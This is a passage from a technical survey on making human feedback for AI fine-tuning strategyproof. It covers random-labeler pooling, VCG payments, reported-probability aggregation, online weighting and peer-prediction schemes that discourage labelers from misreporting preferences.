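They also find that if training and deployment use the same pairs, ordinary pooling gives everyone the same expected value as following a random labeler's answer to each pair. Pooling is therefore strategyproof in this setting when labelers choose without noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two responses with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. The earlier result, that labelers can manipulate pooling because it amounts to a Borda count, applies when developers instead train a policy to find the highest-scoring response among many.

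Following a random person can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something that most people weakly oppose. The losses were limited in four datasets on kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences differed mostly in strength, not direction. The analysis treats each person's fitted reward as exact, so it doesn't cover the estimation errors that make the median method manipulable.

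### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without giving up the highest average reward. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each labeler for the loss they cause to everyone else:

$$t_u=\max_\pi\sum_{w\ne u}V_w(\pi)-\sum_{w\ne u}V_w(\hat\pi).$$

The first term doesn't depend on labeler $u$'s answers. After the charge, the labeler's net value is the total value of the chosen policy minus a constant, so the labeler does best by maximizing the total. In the first example of misreporting, B gives the first labeler $3/4$ but reduces the second labeler's value by $1/2$. After paying that $1/2$, the first labeler keeps only $1/4$, compared with $1/2$ for answering honestly. Developers can still pay everyone a fixed wage, since it doesn't affect how they answer.

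*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines these payments with maximum likelihood. Its main application is an electricity market where households find it easier to compare schedules than to state costs. The method chooses comparisons by D-optimal design, fits a linear cost for each household, and uses the estimates to set the schedule and the payments. With high probability, a household can gain at most on the order of $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors in $n$. With $N$ households, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about $N$ times this amount, so the loss per household grows only logarithmically with $N$.

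The method needs no hyperrectangle, but the theorem requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per person, which is over 500,000 for 1,000 features. It also assumes that developers know how noisy each person's choices are. If someone's choices are noisier than assumed, the method underestimates how strongly they prefer some options to others, and they can benefit by answering more decisively than they feel. Comparing options that come with different payments would reveal the noise by showing how much money offsets a given difference in reward. This would also put all rewards in a common unit, although the same amount of money matters less to a rich household than to a poor one.

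Park and colleagues use a similar charge when labelers report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. To show why the charge is needed, they use a rule that takes the smallest probability any labeler gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. In their example, one labeler believes the probabilities of two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else believes they are 0.2 and 0.8. If everyone reports honestly, the result is $1/3$ and $2/3$. If the first labeler instead reports about 0.87 and 0.13, the result moves to 0.6 and 0.4, which are that labeler's true probabilities.

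With the charge and a matching rule for combining the reports, labelers always do best by reporting honestly. This assumes that they can state their probabilities and that everyone would consider a given distance between the combined result and their own view as bad as losing the same amount of money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could subtract it from labelers' pay.

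| Method | Possible gain from lying | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | Order $\kappa_u\sqrt{d/n}$ | Features that vary independently |
| Random labeler for each pair | None if rewards are known | Acceptance of possibly large welfare losses |
| VCG with estimated costs | Order $d/\sqrt n$ | Payments and known noise levels |
| VCG with reported probabilities | None | Charges in a common unit |

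Developers can also spread the incentive over time. The weighting scheme in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) is designed to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones. Such a scheme gives workers who leave after a few rounds little incentive to be honest.

Other payment schemes are meant for questions with no known correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. Output agreement pays labelers for matching one another, which encourages care when they share a reward but can pay a minority to imitate the majority. The Bayesian truth serum also asks labelers to predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so an honest minority can still earn the bonus. These schemes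 reward only the answers, so a labeler who wants to steer the policy will still lie if they expect to gain more from doing so than they lose in bonus.
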